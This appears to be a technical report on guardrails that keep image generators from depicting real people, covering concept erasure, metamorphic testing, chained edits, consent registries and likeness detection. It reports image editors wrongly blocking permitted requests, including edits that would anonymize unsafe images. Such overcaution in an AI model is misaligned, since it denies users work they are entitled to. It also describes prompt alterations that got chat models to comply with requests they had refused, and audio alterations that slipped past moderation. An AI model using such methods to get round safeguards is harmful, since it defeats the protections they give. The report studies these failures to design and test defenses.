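Shivam and colleagues prove a limit on the edit. If q = (z − μ) · d is the signed alignment before the edit, then afterward

(z′ − μ) · d = (1 − s)q if q > 0, and q if q ≤ 0

so the edit reduces positive alignment but never pushes a token past the retained average. At full strength, s = 1, the token moves to the nearest point with no positive alignment. LEACE, by contrast, also moves inputs on the far side of the average. The limit applies only along d, so it doesn't guarantee that the picture stays the same in other respects.

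### A name and a description

An invented example with two features shows when the method acts. The first feature responds to the senator's name, and the second responds to a description of him that doesn't name him. The retained average is μ = (1, 1), and the learned direction is d = (1, 0).

A request with his name produces the code (3, 1). Its alignment is

α = max((3 − 1, 1 − 1) · (1, 0), 0) = 2

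so the full-strength edit moves it to (3, 1) − 2 · (1, 0) = (1, 1), the retained average. At half strength it would end at (2, 1).

A request with only the description produces (1, 4). Its alignment is

α = max((1 − 1, 4 − 1) · (1, 0), 0) = 0

so it passes unchanged, however large the second feature is. If the drawing network has learned to connect that description with the senator's face, the user still gets a picture of him.

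The method therefore acts only when a request activates the learned direction. It finds that direction by comparing prompts that contain a name with prompts that don't, so the direction mostly reflects the name's effect. In the example that Shivam and colleagues analyze token by token, alignment with the direction for Elon Musk is concentrated at the tokens of his name.

The direction can still detect some descriptions. Two phrases that identified Musk through his companies aligned with his direction 63% and 55% as strongly as his name did, and the researchers show a picture in which the method removed him from such a request. Bill Gates, one of Musk's neighbors, aligned only weakly with Musk's direction. Descriptions of Barack Obama also activated Obama's direction more strongly than his neighbor Joe Biden did. The method probably works on a description only to the extent that the text encoder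 associates it with the person's name.

The example also shows this method's advantage over subtracting a fixed amount. Subtracting 4 · d from every request would change the name's code to (−1, 1), well past the average, and the description's code from (1, 4) to (−3, 4), even though the description had no alignment. It could also needlessly change a request for an unrelated person.

### Eight celebrities and their neighbors

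Shivam and colleagues erased eight people, one at a time: Obama, Biden, Musk, Gates, Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo, Bradley Cooper and Scarlett Johansson. For each person they chose four neighbors, such as Natalie Portman and Emma Stone for Johansson, and added nine general prompts, such as one for a businessman. They compared their method with six others. ESD and UCE edit the model's weights, SLD changes the guidance during generation, SAeUron weakens features in the drawing network, and Concept Steerers and One-Step subtract fixed directions.

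The table's first two columns of figures come from CLIP, which measures how well a picture fits its request. Every method ran at full strength for these columns. A good method produces a large drop for the target and a small one for everyone else. The last column comes from ArcFace and is the average change in the target's face minus the average change in the neighbors' faces, so higher is better. For that column, every method with adjustable strength except Counterfactual Feature Steering ran at the setting that gave its best overall CLIP result.

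| Method | Target: drop in fit | Neighbors and general prompts: drop in fit | Net change in faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Feature Steering | 30.6% | 1.1% | 0.636 |
| UCE | 23.5% | 3.7% | 0.543 |
| SAeUron | 45.0% | 25.5% | 0.300 |
| ESD | 39.4% | 13.2% | 0.138 |
| One-Step | 43.8% | 33.7% | 0.136 |
| SLD | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.093 |
| Concept Steerers | 47.9% | 44.7% | −0.077 |

Four methods changed the target's pictures more than Counterfactual Feature Steering did, but they did at least twelve times as much damage to the other pictures. Counterfactual Feature Steering's lead in the CLIP comparison shrinks when the other methods are run at their best strengths. It scores 0.296 at full strength (the first column minus the second), while Concept Steerers scores 0.279 at its best setting. The lead is clearer for faces, where only UCE comes close.

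A separate check used ArcFace to compare faces in pictures made before and after the edit. The average similarity was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for the neighbors. The neighbors' score was high partly because both pictures in each pair started from the same random static. Even without an edit, the model drew some celebrities so inconsistently that their portraits scored only about 0.15 against one another, although most targets scored between 0.45 and 0.66. The check covered only 38 target pictures and 56 neighbor pictures, and the software found no face in 20.8% of the targets' pictures.

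An average of 0.160 doesn't show how many pictures a viewer or a matcher would still recognize. When George and colleagues tested whether software could reconstruct faces from embeddings, they accepted a match at an ArcFace similarity of 0.105, where missed and false matches were equally common. Their ArcFace model and pictures may differ from those of Shivam and colleagues, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but some of the erased faces might count as matches at such a low threshold. Shivam and colleagues don't report a recognition rate like the 4.3% for MACE or the 0% for Tian and colleagues' method, so their results don't show which of the three methods removes a person most reliably.

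It does offer some evidence that the sparse autoencoder is useful. When the team applied the same bounded edit directly to the text encoder's activations, it removed the target slightly better, but the neighbors' faces kept a similarity of only 0.722, compared with 0.848 with the autoencoder. The team tuned the number of features and the choice of layer on Musk, one of the eight test cases, so his results may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

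### Requests nobody has tested

Neither Shivam and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report results for requests that change a person's gender, age or stated kinship. Like the methods that edit a model's response to a name, their methods could work well when such a request contains the person's name, because the name's tokens should still activate the erased features.

Counterfactual Feature Steering may be less reliable at removing identity when a prompt adds words about age or family. The method learns a separate direction for each token position, and the added words can move the name to a position where few of the 4,000 prompts had a name. The text encoder also mixes information between tokens, so part of the senator's identity may end up at a word such as "brother". The researchers' measurements don't show how much alignment would remain in either case. This could be measured without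 generating any images, since α depends only on the text.

If the name is missing, the outcome depends on whether the remaining words activate the direction, as the phrases about Musk's companies partly did. If the user uploads a photograph, an edit to the text encoder may have nothing to act on. Features in the drawing network might respond to the face itself. *TINA+* found that visual knowledge often survives erasure, which suggests that such features exist, but the network may have none for a private individual.

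### Damage to similar people

A broader direction would cover more descriptions and altered requests, but it would also affect more people who resemble the target. The model would then treat different people as the same, which is the generator's version of excessive invariance. Some methods already badly damage the model's ability to depict other people. In Tian and colleagues' test, after ESD erased 50 celebrities, the celebrity classifier recognized only 10.4% of the pictures of the 100 celebrities the model was supposed to keep. The figure was 2.8% after AdvUnlearn and 84.6% after MACE.

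Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, explain that the direction for one celebrity also contains what the model knows about faces in general. Removing all of it harms everybody's face. Their method, CARE, starts with the target's direction t and a table B of the values for M concepts to keep, and calculates

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

This shrinks t in the directions where the kept concepts are strong. Suppose t = (1, 1), where the first number represents general facial structure and the second represents features peculiar to the target. With γ = 1 and a single kept concept, B = (2, 0), the result is d = (0.2, 1), so the edit acts mostly on the target's peculiar features. A larger γ protects the kept concept less and brings d closer to t.

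In tests with cartoon characters, this method removed Snoopy more thoroughly than the one it builds on and did less damage to Mickey Mouse. But when Upman and colleagues erased both characters together, Mickey was harder to remove than with the earlier method.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem with dog breeds, which resemble one another much as faces do. After MACE had erased the Bluetick hound, a classifier no longer recognized that breed, but it recognized the other breeds only 45.6% of the time, down from 100%. The paper's own method, which finds related concepts and restores part of what the erasure took from them, also removed the Bluetick completely, and the classifier still recognized the other breeds 75.9% of the time. When the method erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever,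 the classifier recognized the other breeds 79.1% of the time, but it also still recognized the retriever in 16% of cases.

He and colleagues prove that, for linear methods like LEACE, some conflict is unavoidable when the erased property usually occurs together with one worth keeping. If 90% of pictures of the senator show a suit, compared with 20% of other pictures, a score of 1 for a suit and 0 for no suit would average 0.9 for the senator and 0.2 for everyone else. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so the edit has to distort the suit score, even though suits reveal nothing about the senator except that he often wears one.

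Their evidence comes from chest X-rays, in which drainage tubes often appear alongside collapsed lungs. Hiding the tubes with LEACE reduced a linear detector's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. When they instead removed only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis, the score was 0.865, and the tubes were about as hard to detect as with LEACE. The equivalent for a senator would be to compare him mainly with other politicians in suits, so that the edit removes what sets him apart from them.

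Erasing a person from a model may pose the greatest risk to images of that person's relatives. When Shivam and colleagues compared how the text encoder represents the names of 100 celebrities, Michelle Obama was the closest to Barack Obama, with a similarity of 0.574, followed by Biden at 0.394. The four neighbors they tested when erasing Barack Obama were Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln, so they didn't measure the effect on images of Michelle Obama.

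## What should a guardrail ignore, what should it notice, and how can that be tested?

A provider first has to decide which changes should affect the guardrail's verdict, whether it compares faces, reads requests or edits the model. Without that decision, nobody can say whether a guardrail that allows the gardener's birthday card has made a mistake.

As before, let o(x) be the verdict the rule requires for a request x, and let Tx be the changed request. The verdict is now 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow". The first six rows of the table assume that viewers still recognize the protected person.

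| Change | Required verdict | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Different gender | Same | o(Tx) = o(x) |
| Older | Same | o(Tx) = o(x) |
| Younger | Same or stricter | o(Tx) ≥ o(x) |
| Different style, intimate or degrading scene | Same | o(Tx) = o(x) |
| Different style, any other scene | Same, or looser if the result is satire | o(Tx) ≤ o(x) |
| Protected person presented as a relative | Same | o(Tx) = o(x) |
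| Real relative who consents, shown with their own face | Whatever the rules require for the relative | No fixed relation to o(x) |
| Any change that makes the person unrecognizable | Whatever the other rules require | No fixed relation to o(x) |

These answers are a proposal for a rule that covers every recognizable picture, including those that couldn't pass for authentic. Under that rule, the provider should block the gardener's birthday card, which isn't satire.

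Changing a person's gender doesn't change who is in the picture, but it can change whether the scene is allowed. Some nudity rules treat a bare-chested man and a bare-chested woman differently, so the guardrail has to check the scene again after the change.

A guardrail should never allow a picture because the person has been made to look younger, but it may block one for that reason. For example, a rule may permit a picture of an adult politician in a swimsuit but forbid the same picture of the politician at twelve. OpenAI already treats apparent age as a reason for extra care by running several stages of evaluation for higher-risk categories involving minors.

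Presenting a fabricated news event as a drawing can turn it into a political cartoon, so a guardrail may judge it less strictly. Changing the style of an intimate picture does not justify the same leniency. The NO FAKES bill similarly exempts satire but not sexually explicit replicas.

A guardrail should check whose face an image shows and ignore any kinship label in the prompt. If the senator's real brother agrees to appear in a picture, the guardrail shouldn't block it just because he looks like the senator. This is hard in practice because a face matcher may confuse the brothers, and a user's claim of consent doesn't prove it.

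A sound guardrail therefore needs invariance to some changes and a response in a particular direction to others.

### Why some small change has to matter

A guardrail cannot ignore every change too small to turn one person into another, because resemblance is not transitive. Person A can look like person B, and B like C, even though A looks nothing like C.

Suppose x₀ is a portrait of the senator and xₙ is a portrait of a stranger, with a series of pictures between them that each differ only slightly from the one before. If the guardrail gives the same verdict to every pair of neighbors, then

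g(x₀) = g(x₁) = g(x₂) = … = g(xₙ)

so it must either block the stranger or allow the senator.

This is a form of an ancient puzzle about heaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are apparently not a heap either. Some philosophers think "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, while others think there is no fact about where heaps begin. Software that can only block or allow still has to draw a line somewhere.

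Experiments can at least show where viewers would put it. In *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*, Chauhan, Kotlewska and colleagues (2020) blended the faces of three graduate students with those of strangers. Fifteen people who knew the students saw each blend for one second and then chose which of the two original faces it resembled more. They chose the student for 79.1% of the blends that contained 60% of the student's face, 41.3% of those that contained half, and 16.3% of those that contained 40%.

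The 41.3% figure shows that people who know a face are slightly strict about it, since an even blend looked to them more like the stranger. Most of the change in opinion happens between 60% and 40%, so many viewers will disagree with any line a provider draws in that range. The participants could see both faces when they answered, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have named the student unprompted.

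A provider can set a different cut-off for each rule. It could block an intimate picture if one viewer in five would recognize the person, but block a political cartoon only if most would. The cut-offs should differ because a wrong decision has different consequences in each case.

### Several edits in a row

People rarely stop at one edit. A user may upload a photograph, make the person older, change the clothes and then ask for a drawing. Each edit starts from the previous result.

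A guardrail that checks each picture separately can lose track of who the person is. It may recognize a senator in the uploaded photo, fail to recognize him after an edit makes him look eighty, and treat every later picture as one of an unknown old man. The provider can prevent this by applying the first identification to later edits, but it then has to decide when that identification should expire.

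A guardrail that uses face embeddings can reach different results depending on which pictures it compares. Suppose each edit turns the embedding by 20 degrees in the same direction, and the match threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.40. Each picture then scores 0.94 against the one before it, but the scores against the original photograph after one, two, three and four edits are 0.94, 0.77, 0.50 and 0.17. A guardrail that compares each picture with the previous one would keep matching the face to the senator however far it had changed, while one that compares each picture with the original would stop matching it at the fourth edit.

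Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about image quality in *ConserveEdit*. They want an editing program to change only what the user asked for, and they warn of "goalpost drift", in which a program that keeps describing the latest picture gradually ends up using an altered identity as its reference. They prove that checking every edit against the source image limits the total change however many edits follow, whereas checking against the latest image lets the change grow with each step.

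Their experiments also support testing each requirement separately. When a program applied edits inside automatically chosen regions without further tests, it altered a face or text that should have stayed the same in 48% of cases. Requiring each edit to pass separate tests for progress, preservation and quality reduced this to 2%. Jiang and colleagues prove that no single weighted score can reproduce those tests, because a large gain on one can hide a loss on another. Similarly, if a provider averaged its guardrail's missed pictures and wrongly blocked pictures into one score, a large improvement in one could hide a decline in the other.

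*AnchorEdit* (2026) uses both comparisons to evaluate editing programs. A vision-language model receives the first image as an "identity anchor", along with the previous image, and rates the result on a scale where scores of 3 to 4 mean the subject looks like a different person. A guardrail could use the same setup.

Comparing an edited image with the original can also mislead, because a face matcher may fail to recognize a person whom viewers still recognize. The record of the user's requests can help explain a low match score. If the user asked only for an older face, the matcher has probably failed, but if the user asked for a completely new face, it is more likely that the person is no longer recognizable.

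This will matter more as editing programs improve. In an example from *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026), a chef's face drifted from the first edit and had changed substantially by the tenth. When training included a component that preserves identity, the chef stayed much more recognizable through the same ten edits. A provider can no longer count on editing programs to lose a protected person's likeness by accident, as older ones sometimes did.

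### Testing verdicts in pairs

Testers can check a guardrail against the table without knowing the right verdict for every picture in advance, as long as they know how two verdicts should be related. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs whose answers are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest, but if every link is the same length in both directions, the shortest route back must be as long as the shortest route out. If the program gives two different lengths, at least one is wrong. Matching lengths don't prove that the program is right, because it could make the same mistake twice.

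*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language software and distinguished the two kinds of test that the table requires. In an *invariance test*, something irrelevant is changed and the output should stay the same. In a *directional expectation test*, something relevant is changed and the output should move in a certain direction. Google's commercial tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed 20.8% of the invariance tests that swapped one place name for another. It also failed 34.6% of the directional tests that added a negative phrase, by rating the text as more positive.

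One task that Ribeiro and colleagues tested resembles an identity rule. The software had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. When they replaced a name with another name in both questions, the answer should have stayed the same, but the language model BERT changed its answer 11.8% of the time. When they changed the name in only one question, the two questions were about different people, but BERT still called them duplicates 35.1% of the time, a more frequent error that a test of invariance alone would have missed.

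*MTTM* (2023) applied the method to text moderation, and *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) applied it to text inside pictures. Wang, Wu and colleagues extended it to sound in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025). They accepted a change only if it preserved the meaning, reflected what real users do and was precisely defined, and they had people confirm that the altered clips were still harmful. The maximum share of altered clips that got past each of five commercial services ranged from 16.7% to 51.1%. Retraining an academic model on such clips reduced its error rate to nearly zero without lowering its accuracy on the original test set. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of change missing from its training.

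*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) contains the most useful warning for anyone testing a guardrail. The researchers treated the safety claims in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as specifications. Outsiders could test 29 of the 56 claims by sending prompts, and an established safety benchmark had relevant prompts for only 17 of those 29. The researchers then altered the benchmark's prompts and looked for cases in which a model refused the original but complied with the altered version.

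Automated classifiers flagged 312 such cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 (6.1%). In the others, the alteration had changed the request itself, or the model hadn't really complied. A report based on the classifiers alone would therefore have overstated the number of failures sixteenfold. The 19 confirmed cases still contradicted six of the nine claims the team could test this way, so the method did find real failures.

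A test of identity rules could overcount failures if the team assumed that every altered picture still showed the protected person. It could also miss real failures if it relied on an automated grader, as OpenAI's tests do. To avoid both problems, the test needs human viewers who know the person.

### A test with people who know the subject

A provider could recruit 20 volunteers, each with friends or colleagues willing to act as raters, and add the volunteers to its list of people whom nobody may depict. Even a plain portrait would break that rule, so the test doesn't require degrading pictures of anyone. Testing a ban on depicting people in particular situations would also require a set of scenes.

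Each pair contains an ordinary request that the guardrail blocks and the same request with one surface attribute or stated relationship changed. During the test, the guardrail records its verdicts without enforcing them, so the raters can see every picture.

The raters see the changed picture without the original, because someone who has just watched a face change keeps recognizing it for longer. They name the person without choosing from a list, then see an ordinary photograph to confirm that they know the volunteer. The team decides before the test what share of raters must name the person, such as half. For invented relatives, some raters could also see the label, to test whether it affects recognition.

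The test also needs controls that the guardrail should allow. Images of strangers with the same changes show whether it reacts to old age or ink lines instead of identity. Images of look-alikes and consenting siblings show whether it ignores so many differences that it mistakes one person for another. All the results in this table are invented.

| Pictures | Number | Correct verdict | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
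|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed, raters recognize the volunteer | 170 | Block | 34 allowed | 20% |
| Changed, raters do not recognize the volunteer | 30 | Allow | 18 blocked | 60% |
| Strangers with the same changes | 200 | Allow | 6 blocked | 3% |
| Look-alikes and siblings | 100 | Allow | 22 blocked | 22% |

The guardrail allowed 46 of the 200 changed pictures, but 12 of those no longer showed anyone the raters knew. The failure rate is therefore 34 out of 170, or 20%. With p for the failure rate and n for the number of recognizable pictures, the usual 95% interval is

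p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.20 ± 0.06

or about 14% to 26%.

This interval is too narrow if the failures cluster by volunteer. One volunteer with an easily altered face could account for many of them, so the 170 pictures contain less information than 170 pictures of different people would. If failures have a correlation of 0.2 between pictures of the same volunteer, the interval widens to about 10% to 30%. Recruiting more volunteers would narrow it more effectively than making more pictures of the same 20.

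The average can also hide a weakness. If 20 of the 34 failures came from 40 recognizable drawings, the guardrail would miss half the drawings and only 11% of everything else. The provider should therefore report each kind of change separately.

The same pictures can show whether a new version of the guardrail is better. Suppose it catches 20 of the 34 pictures that the old one missed but misses 6 that the old one caught. Its failure rate falls to 20 out of 170, or 12%. McNemar's test, which OpenAI used to compare its image models, uses only the pictures on which the two versions disagree. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur about 0.9% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

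However, if the new version also blocks 35 of the 100 look-alikes and siblings instead of 22, it protects some people better but restricts others more. Readers would not see this in a report that gave only the failure rate.

A test with volunteers can cover only requests that include uploaded photographs, because the generator has probably never learned the volunteers' faces and can't draw them otherwise. To test names, descriptions or concept erasure, the provider would need to use celebrities as the subjects and find raters who recognize them.

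### Which remedy addresses which failure

A test that reports each change separately also helps a provider choose a remedy, because the available ones address different failures.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the request and the upload together | A harmless-looking request whose meaning depends on the photograph | A likeness that neither one reveals |
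| Output check by a reasoning model | A face or scene that the request didn't mention | People the model can't recognize |
| Consent registry | Not knowing who wants protection or who has agreed | Altered faces, and companies that don't consult it |
| Likeness detection on platforms | Material from generators without guardrails | Private sharing, and faces that the matcher doesn't find |

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for judging requests and pictures together, in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. They combined 660 safe and unsafe images with the same nine editing instructions, so any difference in verdicts on the same instruction had to come from the images. Google's Gemini blocked 87.1% of requests with a harmful instruction, and OpenAI's GPT Image blocked 81.6%. When the instruction was neutral, such as improving the quality, but the image was unsafe, Gemini blocked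 only 24.2% and GPT Image 22.4%. When the instruction was harmful, whether the image was safe or unsafe changed the share of allowed requests by less than half a percentage point.

The systems also blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of requests that they should have allowed. About a fifth of the requests to hide or anonymize something in an unsafe image failed, although those edits would have reduced the harm.

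Yang and colleagues didn't test identity rules, and they used smaller or older models than the current ones, including a "mini" version of OpenAI's 2025 generator. OpenAI now says it analyzes uploads and requests together. The study's results still suggest where systems most need to improve at judging an image and a request together. OpenAI's and Google's systems both responded most strongly to the image when it was sexual, perhaps because developers have worked on detecting nudity for years. For unsafe political images, OpenAI's system allowed 70.4% of edits and Google's allowed 34.8%.

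A reasoning model that checks outputs can apply a written policy to the whole picture, including distinctions such as satire versus degradation. Choi and colleagues' combined defense is evidence that checking the picture as well as the text helps, but it is not evidence about the changes discussed here. The objection to such a check is the computing time it needs. At OpenAI's volume of 3 billion images a week, one second per image would add up to about 95 years of computing time every week. A provider could save the slower check for pictures that contain a realistic face or come from an uploaded photograph, but it would then depend on a faster check to select them.

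Neither remedy helps if the provider doesn't know whom to protect. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*, Blanchett and Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, launched a free registry in June 2026 where anyone can set rules for how AI uses their identity. The Human Consent Foundation, the organization behind the registry, explains in *Protect Human Creativity* that people can allow a use, allow it with terms such as credit or payment, or prohibit it, and that software can read their answers.

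A registry could settle the case of the consenting brother, who could record his permission once instead of relying on each user's word. It could also spare private individuals from registering with every provider separately. But no company has to consult it, according to Clubic's *Cate Blanchett lance à Bruxelles un registre* (2026). An entry records only what a person wants, so the guardrail must still identify the old woman in the ink drawing as the person who made the entry.

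Likeness detection works after publication, so it can find material from any generator, including an open-weight model on a personal computer. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, describes YouTube's version, which is open to adult creators in many countries. A creator enrolls with an identity document and a short selfie video, from which YouTube computes a face template. The system compares each new upload with the enrolled templates and queues possible matches for the creator to review.

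This arrangement leaves the final check to someone who certainly knows the face. The software still has to find the video first, so an aged or cartoon version that scores below the threshold may never reach the queue. YouTube doesn't scan older videos. As with a provider's own gallery, the software has to examine the faces of people who never enrolled, although Google says it doesn't store those faces. Google keeps an enrolled person's template for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they turn the feature off.

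YouTube also has a procedure for satire that image generators generally lack. It considers parody and satire before removing a video. Since August 2026, an enrolled person's claim can block a video completely, but the uploader can dispute the claim by citing consent, parody or public interest, or by arguing that the content isn't AI-made or that the match is wrong. A creator with a famous brother could use the last argument if the system confused the two. A claim doesn't count as a strike against the channel.

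The person who files the claim may be the politician the video mocks, and the dispute may outlast the election campaign. Judging a picture is even harder for a generator, which must decide within seconds and can't see where the picture will appear. For political cartoons, a provider could reasonably let the generator make the picture and leave disputes to the platform that publishes it. Removing an intimate picture after it is published comes too late, so the generator has to block it.
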